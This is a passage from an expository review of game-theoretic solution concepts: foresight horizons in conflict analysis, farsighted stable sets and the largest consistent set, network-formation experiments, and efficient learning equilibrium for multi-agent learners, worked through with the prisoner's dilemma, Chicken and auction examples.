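Suppose the players are at Up and Right, where Row gets 2. Row could move Down to get 4. At horizon 2, Column would reply with Left, leaving Row with 1, so Row stays. At horizon 3, Row could answer Left by moving Up, which gives Column only 1. Column therefore wouldn't choose Left, and Row moves Down. At horizon 4, Column could answer that last move with Right, returning play to Up and Right, so Row stays again. Row's choice keeps alternating as the horizon grows. The game has two equilibria, (2, 4) and (4, 2), at even horizons and none at odd horizons.

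The same game shows that sequential stability does not imply symmetric metarationality. At (2, 4), Column benefits from replying with Left, but Row can escape by moving Up for a payoff of 3. The table compares the concepts on all three games.

| Concept | Prisoner's dilemma | Chicken | Third game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nash (horizon 1) | DD | One driver swerves (two outcomes) | None |
| GMR | CC, DD | Any outcome except the crash | (2, 4), (4, 2) |
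| SMR | CC, DD | Any outcome except the crash | None |
| SEQ | CC, DD | One driver swerves (two outcomes) | (2, 4), (4, 2) |
| Horizon 2 | CC, DD | None | (2, 4), (4, 2) |
| Horizon 3 | CC, DD | Both swerve | None |
| Horizon 4 | CC, DD | Both swerve | (2, 4), (4, 2) |

The third game has no SMR equilibrium, but every finite two-player game where players can switch freely between their strategies has a GMR equilibrium. One such equilibrium is the outcome where each player chooses the action that secures their guarantee.

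Non-myopic stability is meant to remove the arbitrary horizon by letting h grow without bound, but in the third game the limit does not exist. Madani and Hipel instead end play when it returns to the starting state, which means a horizon of 4 in a game with four states. This would give the third game two equilibria that disappear at horizon 5. More foresight often leaves a game with no equilibrium. In *Limited-move equilibria In 2 × 2 games*, Zagare (1984) compared the 78 different two-by-two games in which players rank all four outcomes strictly. Sixty-nine had equilibria under the one-move and two-move rules and 57 under the three-move rule, but only 37 had a non-myopic equilibrium.

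It may also be unrealistic. Madani and Hipel cite experiments in which people were often unable to think more than a few moves ahead. A short horizon is more plausible, but then the analyst has to know how short, since in Chicken horizons of one, two and three moves give three different answers. (Theories of farsighted stability also drop the limit on foresight, and let coalitions move together.)

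### Which moves belong in the model?

Kato shows how stability can change when a game is embedded in a larger one that adds states and moves but leaves the original ones unchanged. The additions can destroy Nash stability but never create it, because any improvement available in the small game is still available in the large one. They can either create or destroy GMR, SMR and SEQ stability, which also depend on sanctions, because a sanction deters only if the model includes it.

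In Kato's example, player 1 can move from state s to a state t that it prefers. Nobody can respond, so s is unstable. If player 2 can move from t to a new state u, which player 2 prefers to t and player 1 likes less than s, this sanction makes s stable for player 1 under all three concepts. If player 1 can also reach a state w that it prefers to s, and nobody can respond, s becomes unstable again. In the prisoner's dilemma, an option to defect and then leave would have the same effect as w. Row would keep its payoff of 5, and CC would no longer be an equilibrium.

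Kato also proves that all three concepts reduce to Nash stability for a player with transitive preferences if no move by anyone makes that player worse off. Once the player improves on s, no later move can leave it worse off than at s, so no sanction is possible. The dilemma doesn't meet this condition, because Column's defection hurts Row. The three concepts can therefore add stable states beyond Nash only if players can harm each other, and removing a harmful option can remove an equilibrium.

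*A Four-Valued Graph Model for Conflict Resolution* (Kato, 2026) gives an example with two nations that have both de-escalated. Nation B would gain by escalating alone, but A would escalate in return, and B likes that outcome less than mutual de-escalation. Once both have escalated, either can start a nuclear exchange. If the analyst excludes every state that is one move away from nuclear war, to keep the players safe, this rules out A's retaliation. Mutual de-escalation is then no longer stable under any of the four concepts if B really is able to escalate.

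The same paper reports a formalisation in Lean 4, a language for computer-checked proofs. The formalisation confirms the relations between the four concepts and shows that they hold without any assumptions about preferences. It also confirms that the rule against moving twice in a row can affect stability. If an opponent can move from t to u and from u to v, but not directly from t to v, then v can serve as a sanction only without the rule. A state may therefore be GMR stable without the rule but not with it.

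### Do the concepts predict real conflicts?

Madani and Hipel write that these concepts have proved reliable in predicting how historical disputes over water and the environment ended. Kilgour, Hipel and Fang (1992), in *The Graph Model for Conflicts as a Negotiation Support Tool*, give an example from a trade dispute. In 1986 the American lumber industry petitioned for a duty on Canadian softwood, which it said Canada subsidised. The model covers the later part of the dispute and has 13 states. Six are equilibria under at least one concept, and two of those are equilibria under every concept. In one of these two, Canada taxes its own exports, the US Commerce Department drops the duty and the industry withdraws its petition. The dispute did end this way, and Kilgour, Hipel and Fang say this "confirms the predictive power of the methodology".

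The case is weaker evidence than this suggests. The two states that are stable under every concept are also the only two Nash equilibria, so the newer concepts did not improve the prediction of the outcome. The other four equilibria are all equilibria under GMR, and the dispute passed through three of them before the settlement. Kilgour and colleagues say that a conflict stays at an equilibrium once it reaches one, so in this model GMR wrongly predicted that the dispute would stay at each of those three states.

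Non-myopic stability, which assumes that players look ahead, accounts for this conflict better. In the model's rankings, where a higher number is better, Canada dropped from 6 to 5 when it offered the export tax, and the Commerce Department dropped from 10 to 3 when it accepted. They ended up at 12 and 13. Players who only made immediate improvements would not have taken either step. Non-myopic stability allows such temporary losses, and it also selects only the two final states.

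But Kilgour and colleagues already knew how the dispute had ended when they assigned these rankings. Analysts can also choose among several solution concepts, which makes it easier to find one that fits. Madani and Hipel recommend applying a range of concepts when little is known about the players, and giving more weight to outcomes that are stable under many of them. That makes the choice less arbitrary, but to test predictive power, an analyst would have to fix the states, the rankings and the concept before the outcome is known.

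## Farsighted stability and the largest consistent set

In the stability concepts of conflict analysis, players look a fixed number of moves ahead. In theories of farsighted stability, they judge a move by where the chain of replies will end, however long it is. These theories also allow coalitions, groups of players who change their actions together.

### From stable sets to indirect dominance

Farsighted stability builds on the stable set, which John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern introduced in 1944. Outcome y dominates outcome x if some coalition can move from x to y and all its members prefer y. A set of outcomes is stable if no outcome in the set dominates another in the set, and every outcome outside the set is dominated by one inside it.

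Harsanyi (1974), in *An Equilibrium-Point Interpretation of Stable Sets and a Proposed Alternative Definition*, objected that this definition ignores what happens after a move. A coalition may accept an outcome it dislikes because it expects others to move from there to a better one.

The shared dilemma shows a problem with looking only one move ahead. In DC only Row defects, and in CD only Column does. As in conflict analysis, the players see the current outcome and can respond to it, but here they can switch actions either alone or together. CC then dominates DD, because both gain by switching together. But DC dominates CC, because Row gains by defecting, and DD dominates DC, because Column gains by defecting too. This cycle leaves the game with no stable set. A set containing CC would have to exclude the other three outcomes, but CC does not dominate DC. A set without CC would have to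 contain DC or CD, since only they dominate CC. It could not also contain DD, which dominates both, and nothing in it would dominate DD.

Indirect dominance removes the problem. Outcome y indirectly dominates x if there is a chain of outcomes x = x₀, x₁, ..., xₘ = y such that, at each step k, some coalition Sₖ can move from xₖ₋₁ to xₖ and every member of Sₖ prefers y to xₖ₋₁. Each coalition ignores its payoffs at any outcomes between the one it leaves and y.

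CC indirectly dominates DC by a chain of two moves. Column defects, which leads to DD, and then both players switch to cooperation. Column ends with 3 instead of 0, and both players prefer the 3 they get at CC to the 1 they get at DD. A farsighted stable set is a stable set defined with indirect instead of direct dominance. *Farsighted Stability in Prisoner's Dilemma* (Suzuki and Muto, 2000) shows that {CC} is the only one in this version of the dilemma.

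### Consistent sets

*Farsighted Coalitional Stability* (Chwe, 1994) uses indirect dominance to define a more cautious concept. Coalitions form freely and act in public, but they cannot make binding contracts, so members may later break away. Whether a move is worthwhile depends on which outcomes are stable, and vice versa, so the definition applies to a whole set of outcomes at once.

A set K of outcomes is consistent if it contains exactly the outcomes x that pass the following test. Whenever a coalition S can move from x to an outcome y, K must contain an outcome z that at least one member of S does not prefer to x, where z is either y itself or an outcome that indirectly dominates y. In other words, any move away from x could lead to an outcome in K that leaves some member of the coalition no better off. Adding outcomes to K never makes the test harder to pass, so there is a largest consistent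 set, which contains all the others.

In a finite game, a deletion procedure finds it:

1. Start with all outcomes.
2. Delete each outcome from which some coalition has a safe move, meaning that every remaining outcome where the move could end makes all its members better off.
3. Repeat the test with the outcomes that are left, and stop when a round deletes nothing.

The empty set is trivially consistent, so the largest consistent set could in principle be empty. Chwe proved that it is non-empty under weak conditions, which all games with finitely many outcomes meet. Non-emptiness is harder to prove for games with infinitely many outcomes, such as those where each coalition has a total payoff that its members can divide freely. Béal, Durieu and Solal (2007), in *Farsighted Coalitional Stability in TU-Games*, showed that the set is never empty in these games.

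A farsighted stable set does not always exist. Suppose three players can pair up, leaving one alone. Player 1 prefers player 2 to player 3, player 2 prefers 3 to 1, and player 3 prefers 1 to 2. Everyone likes being alone least. If 1 and 2 are together, 2 and 3 gain by pairing up. Then 3 and 1 gain by pairing up, and then 1 and 2. This is another cycle of three, so no farsighted stable set exists. But all three pairings belong to the largest consistent set. Player 2 has reason not to leave player 1 for player 3, because player 3 might then leave for player 1, and player 2 would be alone.

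### Deletion in the shared dilemma

Suppose first that only one player can move at a time. In the first round, DC fails the test because Column can defect and reach DD. Nothing indirectly dominates DD, so Column is certain to get 1 instead of 0. CD fails in the same way. CC passes because the other player may answer a defection by defecting too. DD passes because a player who starts cooperating alone gets 0. In the second round, CC passes for the same reason, and DD passes because a player who starts cooperating could only end up back at DD. The largest consistent set is {CC, DD}.

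Joint moves change the result. The table lists the moves that decide each outcome's fate.

| Round | Outcome | Move | Where it could end | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | CC | Row defects | DD, where Row gets 1 | Kept |
| 1 | DC | Column defects | DD or CC, where Column gets 1 or 3 | Deleted |
| 1 | CD | Row defects | DD or CC, where Row gets 1 or 3 | Deleted |
| 1 | DD | Both cooperate | DC, where Column gets 0 | Kept |
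| 2 | CC | Row defects | DD, where Row gets 1 | Kept |
| 2 | DD | Both cooperate | Only CC, where both get 3 | Deleted |
| 3 | CC | Row defects | Only CC, where Row gets 3 | Kept |

DD survives the first round because each player fears that the other will exploit the agreement. Once DC and CD are eliminated, that fear has no basis, so DD is eliminated too. Only CC remains, but lasting punishment no longer deters defection from it. If Row defected, Column would defect in reply, and both would then return to cooperation. Row would end with the same 3 as before, and under this test, a tie is enough to deter a move.

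This sharp prediction depends on the players having only two actions. Suppose they can choose any probability of cooperating and can observe each other's probabilities. If they move together from DD to full cooperation, Column can then cut its probability to 1/3. Row then gets 1, no more than at DD, while Column gets about 4.33. Since this could happen, Row can't count on gaining by leaving DD, and DD is stable again.

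Suzuki and Muto proved that, in a prisoner's dilemma that pays 4 for mutual cooperation, the largest consistent set contains every outcome that gives both players at least 1, with or without joint moves. They found similar results for other payoffs. They use the probabilities to represent games with many possible degrees of cooperation. In such games, the largest consistent set excludes little more than the folk theorem does.

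Farsighted stable sets do better here if the players can move jointly. Apart from two special cases that include DD, each set consists of a single efficient outcome, meaning that neither player could get more without the other getting less. But every efficient outcome that gives both players more than 1 forms its own stable set, so the concept does not determine how they divide the gains. Without joint moves, every outcome that gives both players at least 1 belongs to some farsighted stable set.

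### Which continuation should players expect?

A move can have several continuations. The largest consistent set assumes that a coalition stays put if any of them is bad, while the farsighted stable set assumes that it moves if any of them is good. Neither assumption depends on which continuation the later movers would choose.

*Rational expectations and farsighted stability* (Dutta and Vohra, 2017) shows the difficulty with a small game. In a version with illustrative numbers, player 1 gets 1 at state a and can move to state b. Player 2 can then move to c or d, where the game ends. Player 1 gets 2 at c and 0 at d. Player 2 gets 0 at b, 1 at d and 2 at c, so player 2 would choose c, and player 1 should move. The largest consistent set still contains a, because player 2 would also gain by moving from b to d, where player 1 gets 0. If player 2's payoffs at c and d were swapped, player 1 should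 stay at a. The farsighted stable set would then wrongly exclude a, based on a move to c that player 2 would not make.

A related problem is that players may hold incompatible expectations. In another of Dutta and Vohra's examples, players 1 and 2 can each move to a state where player 3 chooses between two final outcomes. Under the farsighted stable set, player 1 moves because she expects player 3 to choose one outcome, while player 2 moves because he expects player 3 to choose the other.

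Ray and Vohra (2015), in *The Farsighted Stable Set*, had already fixed a different problem with Harsanyi's definition by removing the power of a coalition that leaves an agreement to decide what the remaining players get. This power makes little difference when players look only one move ahead, but with farsighted players it can determine which outcomes are stable.

Their version still permits incompatible expectations. Suppose three players can share 1 if player 1 and at least one other agree. In each of Ray and Vohra's farsighted stable sets, player 1 gets a fixed share, and players 2 and 3 can divide the rest in any way. Let player 1's fixed share be 0.5. If the current division is (0.6, 0.4, 0), players 2 and 3 leave, everyone gets 0, and all three then agree on a division that gives player 2 more than 0.4. If the current division is (0.6, 0, 0.4), players 2 and 3 also leave, but the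 new division must give player 3 more than 0.4. Both departures lead to the same situation, in which everyone gets 0, but the two expectations about what follows cannot both be right because players 2 and 3 have only 0.5 to share.

Dutta and Vohra therefore require a single expectation that all players hold. It specifies, for each state, which coalition will move next and where, or that nobody will move. A rational expectation meets three conditions:

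- At a state where nobody is expected to move, no coalition can gain by moving, given where play would go from there.
- Along every expected path, each coalition that moves prefers the final state to the one it leaves.
- A coalition that is expected to move has no other move that would lead all its members to a better final state.

The prediction is the set of states where nobody moves. In the three-player example, one prediction contains just three divisions rather than a continuum. They are (0.5, 0.25, 0.25), (0.75, 0.25, 0) and (0.75, 0, 0.25). A stronger version of the third condition also rules out a move if one of the coalition's members could join a different coalition whose members would all do better. Some games, including the one where three people pair up, have no solution under either version.

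In the shared dilemma with joint moves, the following expectation meets even the stronger version: Column defects at DC, Row defects at CD, both switch to cooperation at DD, and nobody moves at CC. This expectation supports {CC}, so the result does not depend on anyone expecting irrational replies.

If only individual moves are possible, {CC, DD} also meets both versions, but only because of who is expected to act. After Row defects, Column is expected to defect too, ending play at DD. Row would rather take back its defection, since it gets 3 at CC and 1 at DD. Dutta and Vohra mention an even stronger condition, due to Licun Xue, under which any player may interrupt the expected path. {CC, DD} fails that condition because Row could change its mind before Column responds. In practice, whether Row could do so would depend on which player is faster, which the model does not specify.

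Ray and Vohra (2019), in *Maximality in the Farsighted Stable Set*, returned to the concern that coalitions might do better by making a different move or that others might intervene. They argued that many farsighted stable sets satisfy strict requirements designed to address this concern. Newton (2020), in *Maximality in the Farsighted Stable Set Revisited*, found a counterexample to a lemma central to their proof and gave an additional condition that restores it. The condition restricts how the remaining members of a coalition regroup after others leave.

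### Laboratory tests with networks

Experiments on farsighted stability often use games in which players build a network. Two players must agree to form a link, but either can cut it. The standard myopic prediction is that the network will be pairwise stable, meaning that no player gains immediately by cutting a link and no two players gain immediately by adding one.

Kirchsteiger, Mantovani and colleagues tested farsighted stability on 288 people in groups of four (*Limited farsightedness in network formation*, 2016). Each group started with no links. At each stage, the computer picked a pair at random, and those two players decided whether to form or cut their link. The game ended when all four players were satisfied, or at a random point after stage 25. Players were paid only for the final network, and each group played three times. Under all three versions of the payoffs, short-sighted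 players would never have formed a link.

The farsighted prediction was the complete network in the first version and a triangle that left one player out in the second. By the last repetition, about 70% of groups ended in the predicted network, and fewer than 20% ended with no links. In the third version, the farsighted prediction was a line, but only about 20% of groups ended in one, and half ended with no links.

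Groups formed lines without much trouble but usually left them, reaching a line 42 times and leaving it 32 times. Players at the ends of a line earned more than those in the middle, so a middle player could cut a link and hope that the others would rebuild the line with that player at an end. Perfectly farsighted players would have foreseen the further replies that make this move unprofitable. Unequal payoffs alone do not explain why groups left lines, because payoffs in the triangle were also unequal.

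Individual decisions support the same conclusion. In the middle part of the game, immediate gain explained about 60% of decisions to change the network. Allowing for two steps of foresight added about 15 percentage points and a third step about 10, while further steps added very little. Kirchsteiger and colleagues conclude that people have limited foresight, which is closer to the limited horizons of conflict analysis than to Chwe's unlimited chains.

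All the farsightedly stable networks in that experiment were also pairwise stable. In *Myopic and farsighted stability in network formation games*, Teteryatnikova and Tremewan (2019) designed two games in which the two concepts' predictions differ. Groups of three could change links at any time during a 30-second round and earned points every second. The games differed only in the payoffs from networks with two links. The table shows these payoffs and the share of cases in which a network was still in place one second later.

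| Network | Game I payoffs | Game I persistence | Game II payoffs | Game II persistence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One link | 30, 30; 6 for the unlinked player | 0.68 | 30, 30; 6 for the unlinked player | 0.89 |
| Two links | 32 for the middle player; 17, 17 | 0.45 | 18 for the middle player; 24, 24 | 0.52 |
| Three links | 22 each | 0.92 | 22 each | 0.79 |

In Game I, only the complete network is pairwise stable. With one link in place, a linked player could raise their payoff from 30 to 32 by linking to the third player. But the other two would then gain by linking to each other, which would leave everyone with 22. Farsighted concepts therefore predict that networks with one link are also stable, and these networks did persist more often than not.

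In Game II, the one-link networks are pairwise stable and the complete network is not. A player who cuts a link in the complete network raises their payoff from 22 to 24. The middle player, whose payoff is now 18, then has a reason to cut one of the two remaining links, which leaves the first player with either 30 or 6. The largest consistent set includes the complete network because the first player could end up with 6, while farsighted stable sets exclude it because that player could end up with 30.

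When a second cut of this kind followed in Game II, the first player benefited in 45% of cases. At that rate, the average final payoff is 0.45 × 30 + 0.55 × 6 = 16.8, which is less than 22, so caution was sensible in this game. But this depended on how often each reply occurred. If the first player had benefited in 80% of cases, the average would have been 25.2, and the largest consistent set would still have made the same prediction.

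In both games, only the networks with one or three links were stable in the sense of being significantly more likely than not to last another second. One cautious concept based on Chwe's, which requires both players to gain strictly from a new link, predicted exactly these networks. A looser version, which lets one of the players be indifferent, wrongly included the two-link networks in Game II. With a stricter threshold for that probability, between 0.70 and 0.84, the stable networks were exactly those predicted by the myopic concept of pairwise stability.

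Experience narrowed the gap somewhat. The persistence of one-link networks in Game I rose from 0.63 in the first ten rounds to 0.74 in the last ten. In another network experiment, with groups of six, *Dynamics and stability of social and economic networks* (Carrillo and Gaduh, 2021) found that most choices were myopic and that a myopic concept predicted the outcomes well.

### Applying the concepts to learners

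Farsighted stability assumes that players know everyone's payoffs and work out entire chains of replies. A naive learner uses only the slope of its own payoff, and a LOLA learner anticipates one update by its opponent. Such learners may still reach a farsightedly stable outcome, but not through the reasoning the theory assumes.

The deletion of DD is especially hard to apply to learners that update separately. If both start at DD and raise their probability of cooperating to a small ε, each gets 1 + 3ε − ε², which is more than 1. But at DD, each learner's payoff has slope −1 in its own probability of cooperating, so a naive learner has no incentive to raise it. DD therefore remains stable unless something coordinates the move, such as communication or a designer who trains both learners towards a shared goal.

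The theory also counts only final payoffs, whereas learners usually earn payoffs throughout. Dutta and Vohra point out that in models with real time, players care about the whole discounted stream of payoffs. In the third round of the deletion in the dilemma, Row's defection leads through DD back to CC. If each step takes one round of play, Row earns 5, then 1, then 3 again. Compared with steady cooperation, Row gains 2 in one round and loses 2 in the next, so Row does better by defecting for any discount factor below 1. If Column takes ten rounds to react and the return to cooperation takes two, Row gains 20 and loses 4 before discounting. A farsighted learner would then defect repeatedly, even though CC is the only outcome in the largest consistent set.

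## Learning equilibrium and efficient learning equilibrium

Unlike farsighted stability, learning equilibrium does not assume that players know the payoffs. *Efficient learning equilibrium* (Brafman and Tennenholtz, 2004) treats the designers of the learners, rather than the learners themselves, as the strategic players, and each designer's move is the choice of a learning rule. In equilibrium, these rules must be best replies to each other whatever game the learners turn out to be playing.

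Game theorists mostly studied learning to explain how people reach an equilibrium, and they could assume that everyone learns in much the same way. Agents from different designers may have nothing in common, and a designer will switch to another learning rule if it earns more. A pair of learning rules can therefore settle at a Nash equilibrium of the stage game even though one designer would earn more by switching rules. *Evolutionary instability of selfish learning in repeated games* (2021) simulated a repeated dilemma in which the great majority of pairs of selfish learners ended up defecting. When one learner in the pair switched to a different rule, most pairs ended up cooperating, so a designer stuck in mutual defection would have had good reason to switch.

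### The definition

Two players have the same k actions and repeatedly play a stage game G, with payoffs between 0 and some maximum Rmax. Neither knows the payoffs at the start. Under perfect monitoring, both players see both actions and both payoffs after every round. Let U₁(G, π, ρ) be Row's expected average payoff in the long run when Row uses learning rule π and Column uses ρ, and U₂ the same for Column. The pair (π, ρ) is a learning equilibrium if, for every game G and all alternative rules π′ and ρ′,

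U₁(G, π′, ρ) ≤ U₁(G, π, ρ) and U₂(G, π, ρ′) ≤ U₂(G, π, ρ).

In a learning equilibrium, each rule must be a best reply in every game G separately, with no probabilities assigned to the games. A Nash equilibrium of a repeated game involves best replies in one known game, and a Bayesian equilibrium involves best replies on average, given a probability for each possible game. Monderer and Tennenholtz argue in *Learning equilibrium as a generalization of learning to optimize* that learning equilibrium is an appropriate extension of single-agent learning, where a good algorithm learns to do well in any environment of a given class.

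A long-run average ignores anything that happens in a finite number of rounds, so a learning equilibrium can be arbitrarily slow. An efficient learning equilibrium adds a time limit. For every tolerance ε > 0 and every failure probability δ between 0 and 1, there must be a number of rounds T, polynomial in 1/ε, 1/δ and k, such that for every game and every t ≥ T:

- if both players follow their rules, each one's average payoff over t rounds is at least its payoff in some Nash equilibrium of G, minus ε;
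- if a player deviates in round l, its average payoff up to round l + t is at most ε higher than if it had complied, except with probability δ.

"Efficient" here refers to time, not payoffs. The second condition requires punishment to take effect soon. Brafman and Tennenholtz say that a deviation doesn't seem very irrational if it raises the deviator's payoff now and lowers it only after exponentially many rounds.

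### Explore, then play or punish

Brafman and Tennenholtz prove that an efficient learning equilibrium exists under perfect monitoring by giving an algorithm for a game in which each player has k actions. The row player plays each action k times before moving to the next, while the column player cycles through all its actions k times. After k² rounds, the players have seen every cell of the payoff table. They then compute a Nash equilibrium of the game, using a shared selection rule if there are several, and play it from then on.

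If one player departs from this plan, the other stops caring about its own payoff and tries to minimise the deviator's. The difficulty is that it may not yet know the payoffs it wants to minimise, so it proceeds as follows:

1. Assume that the deviator gets 0 in every cell that has not yet come up.
2. Find the mixed action that minimises the deviator's highest expected payoff under this assumption, and play it.
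3. When a new cell comes up, record the deviator's true payoff there and return to step 2.

The punisher never overestimates the deviator's payoffs, so the deviator can beat its minimax payoff for long only if play keeps reaching cells whose payoffs the punisher has wrong. The punisher learns a cell's true payoffs the first time play reaches it, and there are only k² cells. The deviator's average payoff therefore falls to about its minimax payoff, and every Nash equilibrium gives it at least that much. Once exploration is over, neither player can gain by unilaterally deviating from the Nash equilibrium.

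In the shared dilemma, exploration takes four rounds. Row plays C, C, D, D and Column plays C, D, C, D, for payoffs of (3, 3), (0, 5), (5, 0) and (1, 1). The only Nash equilibrium is mutual defection (DD), so both then defect forever and get 1 per round. After T rounds, each has an average payoff of 1 + 5/T.

Column's most profitable deviation is to hide information. In round 2 it cooperates instead of defecting and gets 3 instead of 5, so Row does not learn how much Column gains by exploiting a cooperator. Row begins its punishment by defecting, and Column defects too. Row has now seen that Column gets 3 from mutual cooperation and 1 from mutual defection, and it assumes Column gets 0 in the other two cells. Under this model, Row should cooperate with probability 1/4, which would hold Column to an expected 0.75 whatever Column did. But Column can keep defecting until Row happens to cooperate,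 and collect 5. Row then records that payoff and defects in every later round.

Column gains three points in total over complying, and no other deviation in this game gains more. The average gain per round is therefore at most 3/T over T rounds, which falls below 0.1 once T exceeds 30. For the same tolerance and payoffs up to 5, the formulas in the general proof give about 5 × 10²² rounds. That bound is polynomial but too large to be a useful guarantee in practice.

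The equilibrium also depends on players caring only about their average payoffs. In round 3, Column is supposed to cooperate against a defector. If it defects instead, it gets 1 rather than 0 in that round, and nothing else changes because play ends at DD either way. Column therefore gains by deviating if its discount factor is below 1, though the gain is very small if Column is patient.

### Aiming for the largest total payoff

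Brafman and Tennenholtz also define a Pareto-efficient learning equilibrium, in which the players' average payoffs must add up to nearly the largest total in any cell. In the shared dilemma that total is 6, at CC. After the four exploratory rounds, both players cooperate, and the threat of permanent defection keeps them cooperating. The players now also have a reason to finish exploring. If Column defects in round 3, it gains one point but loses the later cooperation, so it does no better by deviating there if its discount factor is at least 1/2.

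The general existence theorem for this version assumes side payments. A learning rule can include a payment to the other player, and both players value money and payoffs on the same scale. Some such device is necessary because the cell with the largest total may give one player less than it could secure alone. Suppose a lone defector got 8 instead of 5. The largest total would then be 8, with the cooperator getting 0 although it could guarantee itself 1 by defecting. If the defector pays the cooperator 4, both are better off than at CC. (The payment in the published proof sketch can be too small in some games, but giving each player its guarantee plus half of the remaining surplus always works.)

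Brafman and Tennenholtz note that an ordinary symmetric prisoner's dilemma needs no payments, because both players gain equally from cooperating. Even in the version with a payoff of 8, the players could take turns defecting and average 4 each without payments.

They extend the Pareto-efficient version to stochastic games, where the players' actions also affect which stage game comes next. The time limit may then also depend on how long average payoffs take to approach their long-run values, and the players must know in advance how long this takes.

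### What players must observe

The existence theorem fails if players see each other's actions but only their own payoffs. Brafman and Tennenholtz prove this with two games that have the same payoffs for the row player.

| | Game 1: Left | Game 1: Right | Game 2: Left | Game 2: Right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up | 6, 0 | 0, 100 | 6, 9 | 0, 1 |
| Down | 5, −100 | 1, 500 | 5, 11 | 1, 10 |

In game 1, Right is always better for Column, so the only Nash equilibrium is Down and Right, with payoffs (1, 500). In game 2, Left is always better for Column, and the only Nash equilibrium is Up and Left, with payoffs (6, 9). An efficient learning equilibrium would have to reach each game's Nash equilibrium, but only Column can tell the games apart. In game 2, Column can behave as it would in game 1, and Row will end up playing Down. Column then gets 10 instead of 9, while Row gets 1 instead of 6.

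The payoff requirement fails here, but these two games still have a plain learning equilibrium. Row plays Down until Column plays Left, and Up forever after, while Column always plays Right. In game 2, Column gets 10 by playing Right, whereas playing Left would earn it 11 once and at most 9 afterwards. In game 1, Column already gets its highest payoff. Row gets 1 in both games and would get 0 by playing Up. So incentives alone do not rule out equilibrium between learning rules, but Row has to give up the 6 it would have got if it had known the game.

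Players need less information in narrower classes of games. If both players always receive the same payoff, each needs to see only its own action and payoff. They play at random until they have very probably tried every pair of actions, and then each repeats the action it was using when it first received its best payoff. Both first received that payoff in the same round, so repeating those actions produces it again. In *Optimal Efficient Learning Equilibrium*, Brafman and Tennenholtz (2005) proved existence for symmetric games in which players cannot see each other's payoffs. In such a game, Column's payoff for playing D against C equals Row's for doing the same, so each player can infer the other's payoffs from its own. The shared dilemma belongs to this class.

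With more than two players, punishment needs coordination as well as information, because the punishers may have to randomise jointly. Brafman and Tennenholtz's proof covers this case only if the punishers can communicate without the deviator. *Learning Equilibrium in Resource Selection Games* (Ashlagi, Monderer and Tennenholtz, 2007) avoids this problem for games in which each player picks a resource, such as a road, whose cost to each user rises with the number of users. Players see everyone's choices but only their own costs. After exploring, they adopt the arrangement with the lowest total cost and rotate positions so that everyone bears an equal share. If someone deviates, the others learn the missing costs by randomising, which the deviator can't block for long, and then settle into a Nash equilibrium among themselves. The deviator's cost is then at least as high as its equal share.

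### Recovering from mistakes

The punisher in Brafman and Tennenholtz's algorithm minimises the deviator's payoff regardless of its own. After an accidental deviation, following the algorithm may therefore not be in both players' interest. In *Robust Learning Equilibrium*, Ashlagi, Monderer and Tennenholtz call a learning equilibrium robust if it remains one after any finite number of rounds of arbitrary play by all players.

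They apply the idea to repeated first-price auctions, in which the highest bidder wins and pays its bid. Each bidder knows only its own value for the item, and after each round everyone learns the winning bid and how many bidders made it. Under their rule, MaxBid, a bidder starts at 1 and then bids one more than the highest rival bid it has observed within a limited window of past rounds, up to a maximum of one below its own value. If it was the sole winner throughout the window, it lowers its bid by one. With values of 7 and 5, the two bids rise together to 4. The bidder with value 7 then wins every round at 5, for a payoff of 2.

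Whether this is an equilibrium depends on the length of the window. If bidders look back only one round, the second bidder can repeat the bids 1, 1, 3. The first bidder lowers its bid whenever it has just won alone, so the second wins every third round at a price of 3 and averages a payoff of 2/3 per round instead of 0. Ashlagi and colleagues prove that MaxBid is a learning equilibrium if the window grows without limit.

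But a bidder that never forgets is vulnerable to old mistakes. Suppose the values are 7 and 3, and the second bidder once bids 5 by accident. The first bidder will then bid 6 forever, although 3 would be enough to win. To be robust, the rule must also keep moving the start of the window forward, for example by having bidders remember only the most recent half of the rounds. The rule then also recovers from a finite period of false announcements by the auctioneer.

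Robustness does not require cooperation to recover after an accidental defection. Under the Pareto-efficient rule in the shared dilemma, one such defection after the exploratory rounds leads to mutual defection forever. This outcome still satisfies robustness because continuing to defect is an equilibrium.

### A criterion for cooperative AI

In *Towards Cooperative Learning Equilibrium in Reinforcement Learning* (2020), Clifton and Riché propose learning equilibrium as a standard for AI systems that act for people with different goals. They also want the outcome to maximise a welfare function, a measure of the parties' collective benefit such as the sum of their payoffs. They point out that LOLA and its stable variant do not guarantee that the learning rules are best replies to each other.

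Their construction divides time into blocks. Each learner optimises the welfare function, and if one deviates in a block, the other punishes it for the next block and then returns to cooperation. They prove that this is a learning equilibrium if each agent can check whether the other's actions come from the agreed algorithm and several technical conditions hold. One of these conditions is that the game contains no irreversible mistakes, an assumption they call unrealistic.

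For agents that can't check, Clifton and Riché built a learner called L-TFT. It estimates how the other player would act if it were learning cooperatively, and punishes the other player if this estimate fits its actual actions significantly worse than a model fitted to them. In the repeated dilemma, two L-TFT learners reached mutual cooperation, while L-TFT and a naive learner ended in mutual defection. In the Coin Game, players earn 1 for any coin they pick up and lose 2 when the other takes a coin of their colour. Two L-TFT learners took only their own coins. A naive learner did worse against L-TFT than against a copy of itself, but punishing it left L-TFT with very low payoffs.

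These experiments test only one deviation, switching to a naive learner, so they cannot establish that L-TFT is a best reply to itself. An exploiter might defect just rarely enough to escape the statistical test. Clifton and Riché also report that they had to adjust the settings a good deal to get these results.

### Which equilibrium would designers choose?

Many pairs of rules are in learning equilibrium, and half of one pair may do badly with half of another. Brafman and Tennenholtz say that any Nash equilibrium of the stage game can serve as the basis for an efficient learning equilibrium. (There is similar freedom among rules with vanishing average regret, according to *Is Learning in Games Good for the Learners?* (2023), though whether common rules of this kind are best replies to each other is a separate question.)

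In Chicken, for example, Row's designer might use a selection rule that favours the equilibrium in which Row drives straight, while Column's designer uses one that favours the equilibrium in which Column does. After exploring, both agents drive straight and crash. Each then treats the other as a deviator and keeps driving straight, because that is the harshest punishment in Chicken. If the payoffs are the ranks given earlier, both get 1 in every round, although either could guarantee itself 2 by swerving.

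Two designers who agree on the algorithm can still fail if they have not agreed on roles. If both submit Row's half of the Pareto-efficient rule for the shared dilemma, both cooperate in round 2, where each expects the other to defect. Each then treats the other as a deviator and starts to punish. They end up defecting permanently, and each gets 1 a round instead of 3.

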